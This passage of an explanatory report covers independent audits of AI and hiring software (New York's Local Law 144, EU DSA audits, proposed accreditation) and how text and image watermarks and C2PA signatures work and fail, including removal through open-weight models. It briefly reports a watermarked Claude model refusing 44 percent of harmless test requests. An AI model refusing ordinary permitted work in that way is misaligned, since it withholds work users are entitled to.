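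However, we can't assume that copying the reform would bring an 80 percent improvement in AI audits. An engineer can measure the dust in a chimney again and compare both readings with a legal limit, but there is no such number for checking an auditor's decision that an AI company "substantially complied" with its framework. A second team could repeat some of the work, such as rerunning a sample of tests or rereading the minutes behind a finding, if the developer preserves the model version and records the auditor used. Scoring the auditor's overall judgement for accuracy and paying a bonus for it would be much harder.

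The market for AI audits is also far smaller than the one in the trial. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms served several hundred similar plants, whereas a handful of developers build the most advanced models and few organisations can examine them. Random assignment might give auditors work outside their expertise, such as sending biologists to investigate a network intrusion. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. It would be expensive in AI too.

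The plants cleaned up because they feared a regulator that often cut off their electricity. Large developers have much less to fear from Illinois, so more truthful audits might better inform outsiders about AI companies without changing the companies' behavior.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools must have an independent auditor examine them every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tools.

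The audit is mainly a simple calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the highest rate of any group, 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

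American regulators often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. However, the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined what employers had published by about four months after the law took effect. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance may differ among other employers, such as those hiring warehouse staff.

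These counts don't prove widespread noncompliance, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software on identical applicants, and only the one whose managers gave the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' survey said that the law didn't apply to them.

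Wright and colleagues call the outcome "null compliance". A missing report may mean that the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Law360 quotes the lawyer Reid Skibell as saying that an employer can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Publishing them could give evidence to people who might sue, and a fine of up to $1,500 a day may seem cheaper than a lawsuit. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, while auditors in the same interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that. Selective publication would explain the gap, but Wright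 and colleagues can't prove it from the published reports.

### What the published bias audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and concluded that even those that followed the rules were poor evidence about bias. An employer may use data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so its report may contain little or no information about its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

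Missing data can change a result substantially. In the example with 200 applicants, suppose 20 more people applied without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1. Some race or sex data was missing in 83 percent of the audits. When Gerchick and colleagues made the worst-case assumption for each group, 70 percent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. That assumption is deliberately extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

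Some of these gaps come from the rules themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also leave out data from certain periods, as long as the report discloses this.

### A regulator that found one problem where others found 17

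The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. A job seeker calling to report a violation would probably have had the same trouble.

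The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of the tools.

New York's experience suggests that AI laws should define who they cover using facts that outsiders can check. The Illinois law does this better, because revenue and computing power are much easier to verify than how heavily a manager relied on a score. A central public register of audits would also have helped. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites, and sometimes found that a new audit had replaced the old one at the same web address.

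### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to frontier AI auditing, because its audits cover how a whole company manages risk. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that platforms publish a great deal of data about their own conduct, but that outsiders often question its accuracy and completeness. Article 37 therefore requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at their own expense. If the audit opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend improvements.

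The first 19 audit reports under the Digital Services Act came out at the end of 2024. The accounting firms KPMG, Deloitte and EY wrote nearly all of them, and many of the platforms were already their clients, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI was also one of the busiest auditors under New York's hiring law.

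The auditors did find fault with their clients. Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who work for KPMG, count negative overall opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms, all except Wikipedia. A negative conclusion on one obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so the results were less harsh than this count suggests. According to KPMG (2026), 72 percent of the conclusions on individual obligations were positive, 17 percent were positive with comments and 11 percent were negative. In the second round, a year later, the negative share fell to 6 percent. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that in that round 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, while the adult video site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments.

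The rising share of positive conclusions may mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or that both learned what documentation satisfies the rules. The reports can't establish which explanation is right, partly because their criteria differ. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some platforms defined their own benchmarks for compliance. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, platforms also excluded some provisions from the audit because they decided these were not obligations. New York's employers similarly decided whether their own tools were covered.

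DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked compliance with the rule on disclosing paid promotion at eight platforms that influencers commonly use. The auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested compliance with different degrees of rigour, yet they found all eight platforms compliant. Someone who read only the conclusions would not see these differences.

Auditors gave no opinion on some of the most important questions. KPMG (2025) lists disclaimers of opinion, in which the auditor declines to conclude either way, among the remarks in the first reports. EY, Deloitte and KPMG had tried to establish a norm of not giving opinions on matters that the European Commission was investigating. Their caution is understandable because a private opinion might conflict with the Commission's decision. But the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects serious problems,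 so the norm leaves readers without an independent opinion where they most want one.

Unlike most auditors, FTI gave X negative opinions even on matters under investigation, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are the closest equivalent to a frontier developer's safety framework. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. Every other platform audited in the first round kept its auditor, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

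Any firm bidding for this work can see that FTI, the one auditor that broke with the norm, lost X as a client after a single year. The switch doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI, since companies also change auditors over price or workload. X still received a negative overall opinion in the second round, as did 18 other platforms.

### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties. A firm might qualify to test whether a model helps with biological weapons but not to examine how a company protects its model weights. Accreditation, which Illinois lacks, mainly addresses auditors' lack of skill and does much less about skilled auditors' fear of losing the client.

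To address that second problem, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a developer can't choose an auditor for its easier terms. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason to be lenient with it, even if the audit firm is independent. An evaluator who recently left the developer may have to judge decisions that he or she helped to make.

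Pooled payment would go further. A state could charge every large developer a fee, put the money in a common fund and have a public body assign each developer an accredited auditor for two or three years. Developers would still pay for the audits but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with a new contract. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. Gujarat shows that a government can run such a system, though for a much simpler kind of audit.

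Auditors also need oversight. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private non-profit body decides who may audit listed companies, investigates poor audits and fines the firms responsible. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. But Congress left companies paying for their own audits, and it did not include the mandatory rotation of auditors that three former heads of the securities regulator had supported. An AI body on the same model would make poor audits more likely to be caught, but auditors would still have an incentive to please the companies that pay them.

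California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would instead have the state license private "independent verification organisations". Applicants would submit a plan for assessing and monitoring AI systems, and the state could revoke a verifier's licence for poor performance. Certification would be voluntary for developers. As introduced, the bill gave developers of certified systems a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by those systems.

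This design could attract developers without forcing them, and competing verifiers might improve their methods faster than a ministry would. But it makes a lenient verifier more valuable to developers, because the certificate protects them in court. The state would have to inspect the verifiers' work closely and actually revoke licences. New York's hiring law shows how easily an agency can neglect such supervision.

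### Cost, scarce expertise and capture

The Gujarat reform nearly doubled the audit fee. Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these numbers tentative. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI yet, because nobody knows how much harm an AI audit prevents. The burden on the largest developers would be small. If rechecking a fifth of an audit costs a fifth of the fee, a $1 million audit would cost $1.2 million, and these developers have at least $500 million in revenue. Cost is a stronger objection for smaller companies, and Desai warns against a process so expensive that they can't take part.

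The shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. Many of the people who could audit a frontier model already work for a developer or recently did, so a long cooling-off period would exclude some of the best candidates. A short ban on auditing a former employer would exclude fewer of them than a ban on auditing any developer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that audit firms subcontract or form consortia, so no single firm needs every skill. New York and the EU both found auditors soon after creating the demand. Their experience suggests that a mandate can produce enough audit firms quickly, but that good methods take longer and need someone to enforce them.

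Capture is the risk that the industry comes to control the people who are supposed to check it. A supervisory body needs technical staff, who will often come from AI companies, and large audit firms may press for accreditation rules that keep out small competitors. Government approval of standards provides some protection. Publishing the results of repeat checks also helps, because it lets outsiders see which auditors missed problems. Neither measure guarantees independence, since governments can also favour particular companies.

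Many of those who propose the rules stand to gain from them. Staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which already evaluate frontier models, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Much of the criticism of the White House Accord's vague terms comes from commercial audit firms. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review, requirements that Schellman, an established and accredited firm, could probably meet more easily than a newcomer. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

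Evidence from Gujarat supports that argument, since honest auditors there had to compete with firms that charged less than it cost to take the measurements. But rules written to suit established firms could also protect them from cheaper competitors that do good work. Audit firms have been quicker to ask for qualifications and disclosure than for random assignment, which would take away their freedom to compete for clients.

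## How watermarks and signed metadata work

Checking a watermark takes much less judgement than auditing a company. A detector compares a passage or picture with a secret pattern and calculates how likely such a match would be by chance. A second tester with the same key and settings will get the same probability. Text is the hardest content to mark because it has no pixels to adjust, so any mark has to be in the choice of words.

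### The green list

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), a Chinese article about the technical report on OpenAI's text watermark, repeats an example from that report. After "The morning was", the probabilities might be 0.30 for "warm", 0.25 for "cold", 0.15 for "mild", and 0.10 each for "calm", "sunny" and "bright". All six words make sense, so a secret key can influence the draw without the reader noticing.

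*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) does this with green and red lists. Before drawing each token, the software uses the secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. Anyone with the key can recreate the split. Because the split depends on the previous token, the same word can be green in one place and red in another.

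A strict version of the scheme allows only green tokens, which works badly when only one word is right. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", and if that word were red, the model would have to write something false. The softer version adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies the token's weight by e^δ before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

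Suppose "cold", "mild" and "bright" are green and have a combined probability of 50 percent. A δ of 0.62 multiplies their weights by about 1.86 and raises their combined probability to 65 percent. "Cold" rises from 25 to about 33 percent, and the red word "warm" drops from 30 to 21 percent.

The detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt. It goes through the text, recreates the split at each token, counts the green ones and calculates a score:

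z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually differs from γT. A z of 3 means the text has three standard deviations more green tokens than expected.

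With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 65 percent of the tokens are green, G is 130 and z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. A detector that used this score as its threshold would have a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

### Why short texts and code are hard to mark

A text of 50 tokens with the same 65 percent share of green gives a z of only about 2.1. About 1.7 percent of unmarked texts would score at least as high. Chance has a larger effect on a small sample, just as seven heads in ten coin tosses is far more likely than 700 in 1,000. For a given green share, z grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling z takes four times as much text.

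A detector's operator chooses the threshold, and a stricter threshold misses more marked texts. Suppose the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent, which means a threshold of about z = 2.3. If each token in a marked text has a 65 percent chance of being green, the detector finds about 98 percent of marked 200-token texts but only about 40 percent of 50-token ones.

OpenAI's results show the same pattern, but with lower detection rates. At a target false positive rate of 1 percent, its detector found about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token psychology passages and about 95 percent of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where there are fewer ways to phrase an answer.

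Code has the same problem. Suppose a program has 200 tokens and the model can choose freely at only 40 of them, because the language's grammar and the names already in use determine the rest. The 40 free tokens will be 65 percent green, but the other 160 will be green about half the time whatever the software does. That gives 26 + 80 = 106 green tokens and a z of 0.85. About one in five unmarked texts would score at least that high. The program would need to be about 5,000 tokens long to score 4.2. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) likewise attributes the low scores of watermarked code to its many predictable tokens.

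A detector can do better by giving more weight to the tokens where the model had a choice. If it counted only the 40 free tokens in this program, z would rise to 1.9, which is still weak evidence. The EU's code of practice allows for these limits by not requiring watermarks in code snippets or in outputs under 200 tokens.

A stronger bias towards green would make short texts easier to detect, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that it can also distort the writing. The bias also changes how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose the right word has a probability of 99 percent and a wrong one has 1 percent, and the two are on different lists. With δ = 0.62, the wrong word's probability becomes 1.8 percent when it is green and 0.5 percent when it is red. The average is about 1.2 percent, slightly higher than the 1 percent without the watermark.

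### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this distortion. As *MirrorMark* (2026) describes, it draws several candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and compares them in pairs over successive rounds. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random value for every token in each round. The candidate with the higher value in each pair advances, and ties are settled at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token in the text.

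To choose the word after "The morning was" in a two-round tournament, the software might draw "cold", "warm", "cold" again and "mild". In the first round, the key gives "warm" and "mild" a 1 and "cold" a 0, so "warm" and "mild" each beat "cold". In the second round, the key gives new values, 1 for "mild" and 0 for "warm", so the model writes "mild". A likely word is still likely to win because the software draws it more often.

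According to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), the default tournament has 30 rounds with two candidates in each match. Running it would take more than a billion candidates for each token, so practical versions calculate the final probabilities without running the tournament. To check a text, the detector calculates each token's value in every round. Tokens in watermarked text have higher values on average because they won their matches.

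The tournament avoids distortion because its effects on a word's probability average out across keys. In the last example, the wrong word has a probability of 1 percent, and the tournament has one round with two candidates. When the key favours the wrong word, that word wins if it is drawn at least once, which has a probability of 1.99 percent. When the key favours the right word, the wrong word wins only if it is drawn both times, which has a probability of 0.01 percent. The average is exactly 1 percent, the same as without a watermark. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem, which holds for any probabilities and any number of rounds.

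SynthID-Text can also run in a distorting mode, which gives up some quality for a stronger signal. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested the non-distorting mode on about 20 million live answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found no loss of quality, according to Nature Asia.

### The cost in variety

The tournament leaves the probabilities unchanged only on average over many keys, but a company normally uses one key for a long time. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was a visiting researcher at OpenAI, designed an earlier scheme that shows the problem. With a fixed key and the same preceding words, it always picks the same next word. A user who sent the same prompt ten times to get ten slogans would get the same slogan each time.

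textGrain, the method OpenAI introduced in October 2026, lets the company decide how much variety to give up. The measure is entropy, which is highest when many words are about equally likely and zero when only one word is possible. OpenAI sets a budget, such as a fifth of the entropy at each step, and the key may use up that much on average.

In the example from its technical report, textGrain first sorts the six words into random pairs. "Warm" and "calm" have a combined probability of 0.40, "cold" and "sunny" 0.35, and "mild" and "bright" 0.25. The key then selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, which changes these figures to 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27. The software draws a pair using the adjusted probabilities, then draws a word from that pair in the original proportions. "Cold" now has a probability of about 0.49 instead of 0.25, but the other words can still be chosen. The average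 of all the sets equals the model's original probabilities.

*TextSeal2* (2026) proves that a distortion-free watermark can't yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy, while a choice between words with probabilities of 99 percent and 1 percent has only 0.08. To reach odds of 1 in 100,000, a detector needs about 17 bits. That requires at least 17 choices of the first kind or roughly 200 of the second, even if the watermark uses all the available entropy.

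*TextSeal2* also found that its own method was within a few percent of the best possible signal on real model outputs, so better ways of embedding the signal can't help much with short or predictable passages. Companies still report that their own methods beat the others. OpenAI's tests put textGrain level with or ahead of SynthID, while Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) reports that Mistral's new watermark outperforms both for the same loss of variety. Mistral detected 91 to 95 percent of watermarked 256-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Part of the watermark's advantage comes from a better detector, which also found more marks in text watermarked with another company's method.

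### Does marking make the writing worse?

In a post quoted by Keyvan (2026) in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, the writer John Gruber objects to a tool sacrificing "an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality, etc." for a hidden signal. His objection applies to the green list, which gives up some accuracy to embed a signal. It is weaker against a distortion-free method, where the average answer should be exactly as good as before but the answers are less varied.

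As the theory predicts, the companies' tests found no sign that watermarks reduce the quality of text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. It also cites Google DeepMind's 2024 research, in which users gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at similar rates, and people who compared the two side by side saw no difference in quality. OpenAI found that benchmark results with and without the mark differed only by the usual random variation between runs.

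These results come from companies that want their customers to accept the mark. The size of Google's test makes a noticeable drop in average satisfaction unlikely, but a thumbs-up is a crude measure, and users may not notice a slightly worse legal argument or a subtle mistake in a translation. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites academic studies in which watermarked models did worse on practical tasks, followed instructions less well or changed their behaviour on alignment tests. Such results depend heavily on the watermarking method and its strength, so they don't show that any particular product has become worse.

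Outsiders usually can't test whether a watermark affects the quality of a model's answers, because they would need the same model without the watermark for comparison. But OpenAI lets customers who use some of its models through its programming interface switch the watermark on and off, so a researcher could send the same thousand prompts with and without it and have people grade the answers blind.

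### Images, audio and video

A photograph has millions of numbers that a watermark can change slightly, so images are much easier to mark than text. In a simple scheme, the key assigns a plus or a minus to every pixel, and the software makes the plus pixels one step brighter and the minus pixels one step darker, on a scale of 256 steps. The detector adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts that of the minus pixels. The two sums roughly cancel out in an unmarked picture, but watermarking increases the difference between them because every change adds to it.

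Suppose the picture of the flooded station in Milan has a million pixels, and their brightness varies with a standard deviation of 50 steps. The pattern's score is its strength times the square root of the number of pixels, divided by 50, which gives 1 × 1,000 / 50 = 20. That score is overwhelming evidence that the pattern is present, even though nobody can see it. If someone cut away half the picture, the score would fall only to about 14, and the detector could still detect the pattern with confidence, provided it could identify which part was left.

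The company may want the mark to carry a larger payload, which is the amount of information in the mark, so that it can include a number that identifies the image, for example. For a payload of 100 bits, the company would divide the million pixels into 100 groups of 10,000, each carrying one bit. The score for each group is only 1 × 100 / 50 = 2, and the detector will read about two of the 100 bits wrongly. After the same crop, it would read about eight wrongly.

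Doubling the pattern's strength would almost eliminate the errors in the uncropped picture, but the changes might be visible in a smooth area such as the sky. A designer therefore has to balance payload, invisibility and robustness. Modern systems usually train one neural network to add the pattern and another to find it. They can hide stronger changes in busy parts of the picture, such as the ripples on the water, but the trade-off still applies.

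Software can add the mark after the picture is finished. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) says image watermarking works this way, unlike text watermarking. One tool can then serve many generators, but if people can download the model, a user who runs it at home can delete this last step. Researchers have also built marks into the generation itself. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so the key can determine a pattern in that noise. The detector then works backwards from the picture to estimate the noise it came from.

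Audio watermarks are small changes to the sound wave, preferably made where louder sounds cover them. Detection depends on length, as it does for text. OpenAI recommends clips of 10 to 60 seconds for its detector and warns that it may not detect the watermark in shorter ones. A video has many frames and often a soundtrack, which leaves more room for a signal, but video compression discards much of the fine detail in which a watermark could be hidden.

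OpenAI's and Anthropic's text watermarks have no payload. The detector can only show whether the pattern is present, and neither company can trace a passage to a user or a conversation. This makes the watermarks less useful for investigating crimes, but it removes one of the main objections to marking everything people write with a chatbot.

### A signed record from creation to checking

Signed metadata relies on cryptography rather than statistics. When the generator finishes the flood picture, the company's software begins a C2PA record by writing statements about the picture's origin and calculating a hash of the file, a short number that depends on every byte it covers. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the record, since adding the record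 would otherwise change the hash.

The software puts the hash in the record and signs it with the company's private key. It also attaches a certificate in which an issuer vouches that the key belongs to the company. The signature ties the statements to this one file. If someone copied the record into a photograph of a real flood, the hash in the record wouldn't match the photograph's.

Suppose a news site then crops the picture with an editing program that supports C2PA. The cropped file has a new hash, so the old record no longer matches it. The program writes a second record showing that it opened and cropped the earlier image, includes the first record as history, and signs the result with its own key. A program that doesn't support the standard will usually drop the old record or leave it in place with a hash that doesn't match.

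To check the picture, a reader opens it in a C2PA viewer. The viewer recalculates the hash, checks each signature, and checks whether the certificates' issuers are on its list of trusted issuers. The last step is essential because anyone can create a key and sign a record with it. The reader then sees the history, a warning that something doesn't match, or no record at all.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these statements and that nobody has changed the file since. The statements could still be false if the signer made a mistake or lied, so the record is only as trustworthy as the company behind the key. OpenAI warns that its provenance signals don't guarantee that content is accurate, legally owned or "presented in the correct context."

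Camera makers and news organisations also use the C2PA standard to document real photographs, so a C2PA record doesn't mean that a picture is AI-generated. The reader has to check what the record contains.

### Why companies use both

A watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys the C2PA record, but detecting it shows only that the picture probably came from a particular company's tool, not when or how anyone edited it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for combining watermarks with C2PA records.

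If a watermark has room for an identification number, a viewer can also use that number to find a stored copy of signed metadata that has been lost. The number requires a larger payload, which makes the watermark less robust, and somebody has to maintain the database of stored copies.

Text can't carry metadata once someone copies it out of a chat window, so a watermark is almost the only way to mark it. Documents can carry metadata, and OpenAI adds C2PA records to PDFs that people export from its tools, but a reader who copies a paragraph out of the PDF doesn't copy the record with it.

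### What the companies mark in late 2026

Companies had watermarking technology for years before they used it widely. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year but had not released it. OpenAI and Anthropic now cite the EU's AI Act as their reason for marking text.

| Company | Text | Images and other media |
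|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | textGrain in ChatGPT in the EU; optional worldwide for customers of its programming interface | SynthID and C2PA on images; SynthID on audio; C2PA on PDFs |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide, on models released since 2 August 2026; older models follow gradually | C2PA on supported files, such as PNG and JPG images |
| Google | SynthID, which the company has also released as open-source software | SynthID on images, audio and video |

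Anthropic marks text everywhere because it has no reliable way yet to limit the mark to Europe. OpenAI chose to mark text only in Europe. A student in Chicago may therefore get marked text from Claude and unmarked text from ChatGPT, although both companies are responding to the same European law.

OpenAI's use of SynthID for images and audio shows that competitors can share a method. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. Massin, who heads Google's work with the EU institutions, worries that too many overlapping labels could confuse the public. Text has no common method so far, and even two companies that use the same method have different keys. Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from Gemini.

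The strength of the text marks also varies by language, although the AI Act's duty to mark is the same across the EU. OpenAI had 500 English prompts translated into the other 23 official EU languages and measured how often its detector found the mark at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detection rate was 69 percent for Spanish and 42 percent for Romanian. OpenAI then strengthened the mark in languages below 60 percent, which improved detection there.

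Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's public checking tool, but only approved researchers and similar institutions can use the company's text detector. Anthropic promised a detection service in August 2026, but most people still had no way to test a text for Claude's mark in late November, according to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026).

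### Checking a company's mark from outside

It is hard to confirm that a company watermarks its text without a detector. Desyatirikov tried to do so with Claude in September 2026. A watermark makes each word choice depend on the tokens just before it, so the test has the model write a number and then pick one of four words, such as types of fruit. If changing the number consistently shifts the choice of fruit, a watermark may be the cause.

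A published version of this test found no watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Desyatirikov found a possible explanation by experimenting with an open model. SynthID-Text switches off when a sequence of tokens repeats, so that repeated phrases don't always continue in the same way. If the software also counts sequences in the user's prompt, copying a number from the prompt switches off the watermark where the test looks for it.

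Desyatirikov then had the model assemble a 40-digit number itself. This time the number had a large effect on Fable's choices and hardly any on those of two older Claude models without a watermark. However, Fable refused 44 percent of the requests and refused some numbers more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed an effect of about the same size. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic added the mark to the two older models and one of them began to show the same pattern without refusing any requests.

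A watermark probably explains these results, but reaching that conclusion took thousands of requests and several failed designs. An auditor with access to the key could generate new text and run the detector on it. If a marking law let authorities demand that access, they would get a far clearer answer than an outsider can.

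## Where marks fail between the generator and the viewer

A company that holds the key to its watermark can usually detect it in a picture its generator has just produced. By the time somebody sees the picture on a phone, another user may have cropped it and a social network may have deleted its metadata. The viewer also may not know which detector to try. These losses compound, so if 80 percent of marks survive each of three steps, about half reach the viewer.

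### Generators that add no mark

Some AI-generated pictures never get a mark. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators found through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They asked each one for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they read the files' metadata, ran the public watermark detectors they could find and checked the companies' documentation.

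Nineteen of the 50 generators (38 percent) put a machine-readable mark on at least some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could have missed undisclosed watermarks that had no public detector. Only nine generators added a visible label, and five of those let users remove it, for example by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

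Eight of the ten generators from companies that built the underlying model marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 run on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both developers use an open-source watermark, but it was missing from many products that other companies built on their models. A mark can therefore be lost when one company builds on another's model, even if no one tries to remove it.

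Outsiders find it hard to tell which companies use watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025, although Rijsbosch and colleagues had detected an invisible watermark in images from Stability AI's own product.

Both counts predate the EU's marking duty, and several large companies have added marks since. Viewers need a detector to tell a watermarked picture from an unmarked one. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reports an August 2026 count of detectors at 13 large providers, which it carried out with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

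### Models that anyone can download

Text watermarks normally come from the software that draws each token, not from the model itself. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls that software. Someone who downloads the model's weights runs their own software, which can draw tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and so produce text with no mark to remove. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, expect malicious users to avoid marked services in this way as open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

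Researchers have responded by putting the mark into the weights. One method starts with a model that has an ordinary watermark, such as the green list, and trains a second model to imitate its output. The second model's probabilities then lean towards green tokens, and the original detector works on its text. Another method adds small secret random numbers to some of the weights, and the detector checks whether a text shows traces of them. In both cases, a user who downloads the model and runs it unchanged produces marked text.

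People usually modify open-weight models. They store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper computer, delete some weights, merge several models into one, or train the model further on their own data. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the existing marking methods against all four changes. Most marks survived some of the changes, but none survived all four.

Newer methods each address some of these weaknesses. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first such mark designed to survive merging, and notes that even innocent merges can erase earlier marks. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that after someone trains a marked model to follow instructions, the mark can remain strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions, which are what most people use a chatbot for. These methods do not help with unmarked models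 that people have already downloaded.

### Cropping, compression and AI editing

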